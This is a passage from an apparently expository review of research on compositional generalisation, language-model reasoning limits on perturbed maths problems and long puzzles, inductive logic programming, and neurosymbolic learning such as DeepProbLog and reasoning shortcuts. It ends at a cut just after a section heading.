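One remedy Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 was to train a network on many small learning problems governed by similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) and called the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

Each training episode uses its own invented language. In one, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" means red, red, red, because "fep" repeats the word before it three times. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. The learner sees 14 examples and has to work out new phrases, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.

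Lake and Baroni randomly generated 100,000 languages of this kind and trained a small transformer with 1.4 million parameters on them. The examples were part of the network's input, and its weights stayed fixed during testing. Because the words changed meaning from one episode to the next, memorising their meanings didn't help, and the network had to learn how to get the meanings from the examples and combine them.

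Twenty-five people and the network were tested on the same language, which had been kept out of the training set. The people gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when that answer was longer than any in the examples. The network did so 82.4% and 77.8% of the time when it chose answers at random according to its own probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

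The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately put such mistakes into its training data, at about the rate people made them.

They also tried the method on SCAN, shuffling the meanings of words from episode to episode during training. The table compares the results with those of the best recurrent networks of 2017 and of the same transformer after ordinary training.

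| SCAN test | Recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, MLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| New commands with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | not given | 0% |

The transformer achieved the "jump" result without a symbolic component, which removes what had looked like a basic limit of neural networks. Lake and Baroni present the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks can't explain systematic thought. But the middle column supports Fodor and McLaughlin's later claim that a network permits systematicity without guaranteeing it, because the same design failed or succeeded depending on its training. In MLC, the assumption that words are interchangeable is built into the training problems, and people wrote the grammars that generate those problems.

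Such practice did not carry over to the length test, where the network got every item wrong. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS, which asks for translations of English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new learning problem resembles the ones in training, even if the individual phrases don't. They left open whether large language models had acquired the same skill from ordinary text, though their preliminary experiments with GPT-4 suggested that it still had difficulty with systematicity.

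### Changing the details of a word problem

With SCAN, the experimenter knows exactly what the network was trained on. But a language model trains on so much text that nobody can be sure a published question is new to it. One way to address this is to change the question's details.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with gaps for the names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

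| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made the least difference. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the average for the variants, possibly because some of the originals were in the models' training data. But all the models answered the same 100 questions, so most would show this pattern if the originals happened to be slightly easier than the variants. A score of about 90% on 100 questions also has a standard error of three percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under a different test, which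 Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

The irrelevant clause has too large an effect for such doubts to apply. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues then added eight solved variants of the same question, without the distracting clause, before the problem. This hardly helped most of the models they show. They conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally.

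That explains the kiwis well, since a number that comes after "but" in a school problem usually has to be subtracted. Some other items are less clear. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might well wonder why it is a condition. In another item, prices were 10% lower last year and the task is to find what Liam should pay now. o1-preview wrongly calculated last year's price.

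The drop also varied widely between models. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 67 points, GPT-4o's by 32 and o1-preview's by 19. The last of these was an early reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its score also barely fell when the problems got longer. This variation would be hard to explain if language models as such could only match surface patterns. The models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

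Wording also affects how well models solve harder problems. *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (Lappin, 2025) describes an experiment by Duchnowski and colleagues with three classic optimisation problems, including finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 solved more of these problems when the question used the textbook formulation than when it described an everyday situation with the same mathematical structure. Either the models did not always identify the structure in the everyday version, or the textbook wording helped them reproduce solutions from their training data.

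### Making puzzles longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles, making each one bigger while keeping its rules fixed. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, two sets of pieces swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

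The researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't write long chains of thought. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which was about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes one interpretation, that the models in some way detected that the task was too hard and reduced their effort.

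Two further findings are more relevant to rule-following. When Shojaee and colleagues put the complete solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the question, so that the model only had to carry it out, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Success also didn't track the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them. A solver that worked only from the stated rules would not depend on having seen similar puzzles.

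### The replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with the language model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments mostly measured something other than reasoning. His clearest example was River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing these unsolvable cases. Their revised paper limits the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They add that the models were already mostly failing at three pairs, where a solution exists, so removing the invalid items does not change the finding.

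Lawsen's other main point was that solutions to the larger puzzles are too long to fit within the models' output limits. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Some models also cut long lists short with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

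Lawsen acknowledges that the token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, and suggests instead that the models stop before reaching it. Stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before a model would need to shorten its answer.

Another explanation is that small errors add up, so success can fall sharply on larger puzzles even if the model is equally reliable at every move. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a list of L moves right with probability p^L. With p = 0.999, this gives 97% for five disks, 77% for eight, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve.

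This can't fully explain the 2025 results. A model that makes an error on about one move in 40 would typically make its first mistake around move 40, but it would complete 31 moves only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at 31 moves, so the chance of an error at each move must have been higher in the larger puzzles, even early on. In some cases the model also failed sooner in the larger puzzle. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

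Language models normally pick each token partly by chance, so Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether this randomness caused the collapse. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed. In Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks, compared with 30 under random sampling. Because the threshold depends so heavily on how the model picks tokens, it is not a good measure of which rules the model has learned.

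This makes it less surprising that the models failed even when given the solution method. They could probably already state the method for the Tower of Hanoi, but made errors in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they got the same result with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known. But supplying the method won't help in either puzzle if a model fails to track the pieces' positions.

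### Results from 2026

Several newer experiments try to separate knowing a rule from executing it many times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) keeps the Tower of Hanoi at ten disks and asks only for the first c moves, which varies the length of the answer without changing the puzzle. It also labels the disks in a random order, so a memorised list of moves is useless. Accuracy still collapses as c grows, and the curve fits a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The same kind of curve appeared when models had to pick numbers from a list so that no two were neighbours and their sum was as large as possible. The question included detailed instructions, so the models did not have to devise a method.

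*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made illegal moves for another 40 steps, and its output after move 63 stated that every disk was in place. Seven disks need 127 moves, but six need 63, so the model may have been following the outline of a familiar solution while no longer tracking the disks' positions.

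*LEAD* (2026) gives the model the optimal strategy and asks for both the next move and the resulting position, so the grader can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or misapplied the right one. In one condition, each step is a separate question that contains only the current position. The rule is the same as in the long puzzle, but the model no longer has to keep track of earlier moves.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on a wider range of puzzles. The nine tasks include Sudoku, graph colouring (giving neighbouring points different colours) and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true). Programs checked every solution in full. The models were accurate on small instances, but their accuracy fell sharply,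 often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and doing well on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

Constraint puzzles are a useful addition because solving them mostly requires search, whereas the Tower of Hanoi requires none once the player knows the method. But the sharpness of the drop is weaker evidence of pattern-matching than Utsho and colleagues suggest. They propose that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern-matching. Yet the formula p^L in their paper, for the Tower of Hanoi, predicts an abrupt collapse for any solver with a small, constant error rate. The failure to transfer from one puzzle to another is better evidence for their view.

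Some recent models succeed where earlier ones failed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed at block-stacking tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's performance stays high when the task is disguised so that it no longer looks like a familiar puzzle about blocks. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the model reasons about how the blocks are connected. It compares the written chain of thought to a working memory, in which the model works down a tower to find what has to move first.

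*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes the most carefully controlled of the new tests. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The model has to reconstruct a secret logical formula one term at a time. Each term is the AND of a few input bits, with a switch that turns the term on or off. The formula outputs the parity of its terms, which is 1 if an odd number of them are true and 0 otherwise.

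Suppose there are four input bits and each term uses two of them. The model already has the first term, which uses bits 1 and 2, and the second, which uses bits 2 and 3, and it has to find the third. In one example, all three terms are switched on, the input is 1101 and the output is 0. The first term is true and the second is false, so the third must be true, because otherwise the output would be 1. Both of its bits are therefore among 1, 2 and 4. In another example, the first term is switched off, the input is 0111 and the output is 0. The second term is true, so the third must be true too, and its bits are among 2, 3 and 4. The third term must use bits 2 and 4, because only those fit both examples.

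Finding the next term always takes the same kind of reasoning, but the model must first cancel the effects of a growing number of known terms. The formulas are random, so the model can't have memorised them, and the test is designed so that it can't guess the next term from the known terms alone. At each step the model is given the correct earlier terms, so its earlier mistakes can't affect later answers.

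Both small and frontier models can find the next term of a sequence when few terms come before it. As the number of preceding terms increases, their accuracy collapses, sooner for the small models. If the models can write and run a program, their accuracy does not collapse, even for the small ones. With or without a program, the question contains all the information needed, and an ordinary program can find the next term quickly. Koplow and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they have to carry out the computation token by token in their own reasoning.

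In 2026, models without tools still lose accuracy when a task needs many exact steps or has many parts to track, even if each step is easy and they know the method. Koplow and colleagues nevertheless credit reasoning models with some ability to handle problems unlike their training data, citing OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The failures that seemed to show that models couldn't combine known parts at all, such as the one with "jump", have turned out to depend on training.

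### What a correct answer leaves open

A model may solve a puzzle correctly because its training data contained the solution. The Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, and the same method works for any number of disks. Disguising the task or shuffling the labels rules out a memorised list of moves, but not a memorised method. Koplow and colleagues' random formulas go further in ruling out memorisation, as do Lake and Baroni's invented languages, in which the network had never encountered the words with those meanings.

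Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models use tools. They compare this to an exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher wants to know whether they understand, not whether software can give the answer. They also point out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, which weakens Lawsen's result with 15 disks. Yet a model that writes a correct program for an unfamiliar formula has done more than look up an answer, because it has stated a general rule in symbols. A conventional computer then applies the rule by following discrete instructions exactly. A correct answer with tools is therefore ambiguous evidence about LeCun's proposal. It shows that a trained network can produce symbolic rules, but the logic still runs outside the network, on the kind of system that vectors were supposed to replace.

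Even without tools or memorised solutions, a network's score alone may not show whether it represents the rule. The people in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment could presumably follow rules, yet they got about a fifth of the answers wrong. One of the 2017 networks scored about 90% on new commands with "turn left", but all 45 of its errors were in commands that joined a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. For example, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice", but not "jump right and turn left". If the network were following a rule with occasional slips, the errors should be scattered or concentrated in the longest commands.

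## Experiments with systems that learn or use logical rules

According to Claim 2, people have to write symbolic knowledge by hand because the search for formulas that fit the data grows too large. Since the early 1990s, researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) have been building programs that do this search. An ILP system takes known facts and some examples, and returns logical rules that explain the examples. Typical ILP systems don't need gradients, so they directly test whether symbols and learning are incompatible.

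### Learning what a grandparent is

Suppose we know that Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Carol and Dave. We also have three examples: Ann is a grandparent of Carol and of Dave, but not of Bob. The system has to complete the rule "A is a grandparent of B if ...", using conditions of the form parent(x, y). The rule may also mention a third person, C.

Three variables allow nine conditions, from parent(A, A) to parent(C, C). A rule can use one of them (9 ways) or two (36 ways), so there are 45 candidate rules. A program can contain any set of these rules, so there are 2^45 programs, or about 35 trillion. With the twelve relationships in Hinton's family trees, four variables and up to three conditions per rule, there are about 1.2 million rules, although some differ only in the names of their variables. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper,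 Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) gives a case with eight relations about lists and numbers. It has at least 3,183,545 possible rules, and the number of possible programs has almost a million digits.

A good system needs to test only a few of the possible rules. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, which proposes a program, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to rule out others. It might begin with "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of B". This rule covers neither Carol nor Dave, and adding conditions cannot make it cover more, so Popper discards every rule that contains parent(A, B). The condition parent(B, A) fails in the same way, and these two tests eliminate 17 of the 45 rules. If a rule covers a negative example, dropping conditions cannot make it cover less, so Popper discards every more general version. It soon reaches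 "A is a parent of C and C is a parent of B", which fits all three examples.

These deductions guide Popper's search, much as the slope guides gradient descent, because each failed rule lets Popper exclude a whole family of rules without testing them.

The facts can also narrow the search before the system looks at any examples. Nobody in the facts above is their own parent, and no two people are each other's parents. Removing rules that contradict this leaves 18 of the 45. Shrinker, a program by Cropper and colleagues, finds such regularities automatically. They gave it ten seconds on each of 419 tasks and then ran Popper. Learning became significantly faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second. For one game, the time to learn a rule fell from six and a half hours to one second.

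Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, ran Popper on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including chess endgames, visual puzzles, string editing and the toxicity of chemicals. Each search ran until Popper proved that no better program existed in its search space. When Popper minimised training errors, its programs averaged 88% accuracy on new examples. This average excludes tasks on which Popper found no program, and accuracy can be misleadingly high when most examples are negative. One domain has 64 positive and 24,585 negative training examples, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 99.7% of the time. Despite these limitations, the study provides many examples of symbolic rules being learned from data.

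### Wrong labels

LeCun called rules brittle, and the original Popper was brittle in one respect. It looked for a program that fitted every example, so a single wrong label could make the search fail. *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2023) fixed this with a version called MaxSynth, which minimises the number of errors plus the number of elementary statements in the program's rules. A rule that exists only to fit one wrong label adds at least two statements and removes one error, so including it would increase the total.

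The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Training labels changed | Popper | MaxSynth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring in rock, paper, scissors | none | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring in rock, paper, scissors | 20% | 59% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | none | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| Another simple game | none | 100% | 75% |
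| Another simple game | 20% | 68% | 58% |

With 30% of the labels changed, MaxSynth still scored above 90% on rock, paper, scissors. Hocquette and colleagues therefore reject the common criticism that ILP can't handle noisy data. Results on real data were weaker, with accuracy between 63% and 76% on four tasks about drugs for Alzheimer's disease.

The last two rows of the table show a drawback of preferring short programs. MaxSynth treats a few awkward examples as noise even when they are correct. It would also fail on the grandparent problem above, because the right rule contains three statements and explains only two positive examples, so returning no rule scores better. Hocquette and Cropper confirm that the method does badly with fewer than ten positive examples, and find that it does best with more than a hundred.

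*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) uses a more precise measure, the number of bits needed to transmit both the rules and the examples. This lets the system learn from positive examples alone. Suppose it has seen three of the ten numbers from 0 to 9. If a rule covers those three and one other number, there are four ways to choose three of the four, so identifying the examples takes 2 bits. A rule that covers all ten numbers allows 120 choices and takes about 7 bits, which counts against the rule that everything is an example. With only positive examples, accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than under the older measure, but it was no higher on noisy data.

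### What people still supply

ILP removes the need to write the rules, but not all the labour that LeCun objected to. Someone still has to choose relations such as "parent", supply facts such as parent(Ann, Bob), which raw images don't contain, and limit the form of the rules. Every task in Hocquette and Cropper's study came with such limits. If a relation needed to state the rule is missing, the system has to invent it, which is much harder.

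A neural network can supply facts, but it will sometimes be wrong. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024) extends ILP to accept facts with probabilities attached, including facts from a neural network. Its system, Propper, chooses rules using cross-entropy, an error measure also used to train classifiers. *HyDI* (2026) uses Popper alongside deep learning to classify chemicals. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to learn a table of how relations combine (for example, a mother's father is a grandfather). A program can then check a language model's reasoning steps against this table.

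### Programs proposed by language models

Another way to cut the search is to let a language model propose the candidates. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, keeps a collection of short programs with their scores. It gives some of the best to a language model, which writes a new one. An ordinary program then runs and scores the new program, and FunSearch adds it to the collection if it scores well.

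One of the problems FunSearch was applied to was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, with three values per dimension, the grid has 6,561 points and 2^6,561 possible sets. FunSearch searched for a short function that ranks the points, rather than searching the sets directly. A fixed program then added points in ranked order, skipping any that would complete a line. This produced a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

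AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs instead of single functions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Its developers also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth.

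Gradient descent contributes to these results indirectly, by training the language model. The model has learned what sensible programs look like, so the search avoids most of the useless ones. But the search itself doesn't use gradients, and it produces a symbolic program that people can read. The method needs an automatic way to score proposals, which is often available in mathematics but usually not in everyday reasoning.

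### Learning rules by gradient descent

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2018), by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette, introduced differentiable inductive logic programming, which learns rules by gradient descent. The system lists the candidate rules in advance, gives each an adjustable weight, and applies all of them at once.

A system might start with three candidate rules for "grandparent": parent(A, B), parent(B, A), and the correct pair of conditions. Equal weights give each a share of one third. Only the third candidate is true of Ann and Carol, so the output for them is 0.33 when it should be 1. One gradient descent step of size 1 raises the third candidate's weight and lowers the other two, which brings its share, and therefore the output, to 0.58. Once training has brought one share close to 1, researchers can read off the corresponding rule.

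Evans and Grefenstette tested their system on 20 tasks involving arithmetic, lists, families and graphs. It solved every task from at least some random starting points. It learned the rule for "grandparent" in nearly every run, but a rule for multiples of three in only about one run in ten. It still worked when some labels were wrong, and when combined with an image classifier, it learned to tell which of two handwritten digits was smaller.

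Its main limit is memory. To find the truth value of "grandparent" for every pair among 100 people, the system has to check 100 possible people in between for each of 10,000 pairs, which makes a million combinations for one candidate rule. It must do similar work for every other candidate, because gradient descent can't learn a rule that was left out. Hocquette and colleagues say that the method can learn only a few rules and only relations between two things, and that listing every rule in advance was infeasible on their own datasets. They were promoting a rival system, but the memory problem follows from the design. In this case, making the search continuous made the combinatorial explosion worse, because the system must keep every candidate rule present, whereas Popper can skip a million rules after one failure.

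Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel's neural theorem prover, from *End-to-end Differentiable Proving* (2017), instead relaxes the requirement that symbols match exactly. An ordinary prover can apply a rule about "grandfather" only to facts that use that symbol. The neural prover gives each symbol a vector and allows approximate matches, so a fact about "grandpa" can also count. A proof's score is the score of its weakest match, and training adjusts the vectors to give true statements high scores. The prover can learn rules in the same way, because the conditions in a rule template are also vectors.

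In one test, a system has to work out which region a country belongs to, given facts about its neighbours. On the hardest version, the prover scored 57 out of 100, a standard method that used only vectors scored 48, and the two trained together scored 77. This supports Hinton's idea of treating symbols as vectors, at least on a problem with fewer than 300 entities. However, to apply a rule with two conditions, the prover has to compare every pair of facts. Hocquette and Cropper list 85,805 facts for WN18RR, a common test based on a dictionary, which would mean about 7.4 billion pairs. Later versions of the prover reduce the number of comparisons by looking up only the most similar facts.

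### How a sum can teach digits

In many neurosymbolic systems, people supply the rules and the network only has to learn perception. The standard example comes from DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. It combines neural networks with a logic programming language that handles probabilities. The network receives two images of handwritten digits, and the training label gives only the sum of the digits, not the digit in each image.

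Suppose the sum is 3. The network outputs ten probabilities for each image, one per digit. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, namely 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. The system multiplies the two probabilities for each pair and adds the products. An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 assigns the correct sum a probability of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Gradient descent increases this by raising the probabilities of 0 to 3 for both images and lowering those of 4 to 9.

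Other sums are more informative. If the sum is 0, both images must show a 0, and if it is 18, both must show a 9. About 300 of the 30,000 training pairs add up to 0, enough for the network to start recognising zeros. Suppose the sum is 1, and the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 0 but treats all ten digits as equally likely for the second. The pair "0 and 1" then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while "1 and 0" has only about 0.001. The second image is therefore a 1 with a probability of about 99%, and training proceeds as if someone had labelled it that way. Once the network can recognise zeros and ones, it can learn twos from sums of 2, and so on.

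In a longer 2021 paper, Manhaeve and colleagues report that DeepProbLog got about 97% of sums right, while a purely neural network trained to predict the sum got about 93%. With a tenth of the training data, the figures were about 92% and 78%. The neural network has to learn both digits and addition from the same examples, so the rules help most when data are scarce.

Logic Tensor Networks, from Samy Badreddine and colleagues, get a similar effect from fuzzy logic. The rule is that for each pair of images, there are two digits that match the images and add up to the label. Training raises the degree to which this is true. The advantage was much larger for two-digit numbers than for single digits. Logic Tensor Networks got about 95% of the two-digit sums right, and a purely neural network got 47%. Four digits can be combined in 10,000 ways, and the networks had 15,000 training examples, so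 the purely neural one had at most one example of many combinations.

Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a penalty to training equal to −ln of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a rule, treating the outputs as independent probabilities. If exactly one of three labels must be true and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that exactly one holds is 0.488. The slopes of this probability with respect to the three outputs are 0.18, −0.24 and −0.26, so training on the penalty raises the first output and lowers the other two, even when the correct label is unknown.

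With 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, this penalty raised a simple network's accuracy from about 78% to 98%. A penalty that only rewarded confident answers raised it to 96%, so most of the gain didn't depend on logic.

Deep Symbolic Learning, which can learn both to read digits and the addition table, got 98.8% of the sums right. Daniele and colleagues then replaced the table with an empty one and taught the system subtraction from one example for each pair of digits. It reached 98.1%, because it could already read the digits. They also trained the system to find the parity of sequences of four images of zeros and ones, and it was 98.7% accurate on sequences of 20. The designers had built in the assumption that the same two-input rule applies at every step, so this result doesn't contradict the proofs that parity is hard to learn.

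Claims that a system has learned both perception and rules need careful checking. SATNet (2019) appeared to learn Sudoku from images, but Daniele and colleagues cite a later study that found the training procedure had leaked the labels of individual digits. Without the leak, SATNet's accuracy fell to 0%.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a way of satisfying the given rules while attaching the wrong meanings to the symbols. Ordinary digit addition avoids the problem because it includes pairs such as 4 and 4, whose sum fixes what a 4 must be. But if every training pair contains one even and one odd digit, the network can read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. It then reads 2 and 5 as 3 and 4, which still add up to 7, so it gets every training sum right while misreading every digit. The error appears only when the network is given two even or two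 odd digits. For example, it reads 2 and 4 as 3 and 5, and gets 8 instead of 6.

When the sum is also an image, the network can take the shortcut of labelling every image 0. If it gives all images of the same digit the same label, only this labelling and the correct one fit all the examples. Of the 1,000 ways to label three images, 55 satisfy the rule, and 0 appears in them 21 times, more often than any other digit. An untrained network that can't yet tell images apart can therefore make the rule more likely to hold by favouring 0 for every image, so gradient descent can start towards the wrong labelling.

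Marra and colleagues repeat an example with more serious consequences from an earlier paper on shortcuts. A driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should. If someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the vehicle will not stop for the pedestrians it classifies as red lights.

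LeCun's objection to rules doesn't cover shortcuts, and computing an exact gradient doesn't eliminate them. Shortcuts also weaken the usual argument for neurosymbolic systems, that people can inspect their reasoning. For example, the explanation "red light" is misleading if the network has actually detected a pedestrian.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the two digit examples, a single labelled 1 would be enough in principle, since it rules out the wrong reading. Real tasks usually need more labels, and one reason to learn from sums was to avoid needing them. Marra and colleagues describe methods that get the labels from pretrained models of images and language instead. This saves work, but the new system can inherit those models' mistakes.

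Adding rules or tasks can also help. If the even-and-odd network had to predict products too, it would get 12 instead of 10 for 2 and 5, and the shortcut would fail. Training the driving system on the emergency vehicle's rules would force it to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. But someone has to foresee which confusion to exclude, and Marra and colleagues warn that satisfying the constraints doesn't guarantee a unique interpretation. They also suggest letting users correct the symbols while the system runs, which requires symbols that people understand. Another of their suggestions is to train on human preferences, but this mostly shapes behaviour and may leave the meanings of the symbols wrong.

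A more modest aim is for the network to be uncertain when the data allow several readings. Many systems can't do this because they treat the symbols as independent. Suppose the training data contain only zeros paired with ones, so the sum is always 1. The network should give equal probability to the correct reading and the swapped one. But if it gives each image a separate probability of 0.5, the sum comes out as 1 only half the time, and training pushes the network to choose one reading with confidence. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice, and that other systems represent joint probabilities. These systems can represent the uncertainty, but they still need more information to resolve it.

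### The cost of exact inference

The other main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find exact probabilities by summing over combinations of symbols. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any logical formula. No known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

When each digit is an image, adding two 15-digit numbers involves 30 images, which can be read in 10^30 ways. Daniele and colleagues compared four systems on such sums. Three of them calculate with probabilities and had the rules of addition from the start, while the fourth, Deep Symbolic Learning, learned the rules from numbers of at most two digits.

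| System | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 93.9% | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| DeepProbLog | 95.2% | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| DeepStochLog | 96.4% | 92.7% | timeout | timeout |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 95.0% | 88.9% | 64.1% | 0.0% |

Deep Symbolic Learning avoids the sum over combinations by choosing one digit for each image. Its arithmetic was perfect, but its accuracy at reading the images was 98.5%. If an answer requires reading 30 images correctly, the expected score is 0.985^30, or about 64%. With 2,000 images, it almost always misreads at least one, although 96.5% of the digits in its answers were still correct.

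The task is easier than the timeouts suggest. People add column by column and remember only whether to carry a 1. A program can do the same with probabilities. Each column has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so numbers of 15 digits require 3,000. The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on the structure of the problem and on whether the system uses it. A common approach is to compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which is fast to evaluate once it is built. In the worst case, though, the circuit is exponentially large. Systems such as KLay evaluate circuits faster by using graphics chips, but they do not make the circuits smaller.

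Other methods compute approximate answers. A search can stop early and report bounds. If the combinations examined so far have a total probability of 0.6 where the rule holds and 0.3 where it fails, the exact probability that the rule holds must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. Marra and colleagues describe a version of DPNL that works this way. EXAL instead samples combinations that explain the label, while IndeCateR gives unbiased gradient estimates with less noise than the basic sampling method.

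A-NeSI, from van Krieken's thesis, trains another neural network to predict the result of the symbolic calculation, using examples that the rules can generate in unlimited numbers. A-NeSI got about three quarters of the sums of 15-digit numbers right, roughly what perfect arithmetic would give if the system read each digit with 99% accuracy. Its approach is close to LeCun's proposal to replace logical inference with a continuous function, but A-NeSI learns that function from the symbolic rules.

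For protein design, researchers have used different methods for training and prediction. During training, they replace the global calculation with many small ones, each estimating the probability of one amino acid given the others. This scales to samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. For prediction, a discrete solver searches for a sequence that satisfies the constraints exactly. Marra and colleagues warn that the quality of such approximations has to be checked for each task.

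## Reasoning in words compared with reasoning in vectors

The hybrid systems above join a network to a separate symbolic program. An ordinary language model takes a discrete step itself whenever it produces a word. If vectors are the better medium for reasoning, a model should do better when it skips this step and keeps its intermediate results as vectors. Researchers have tested this directly since 2024.

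### How a model turns a vector into a word

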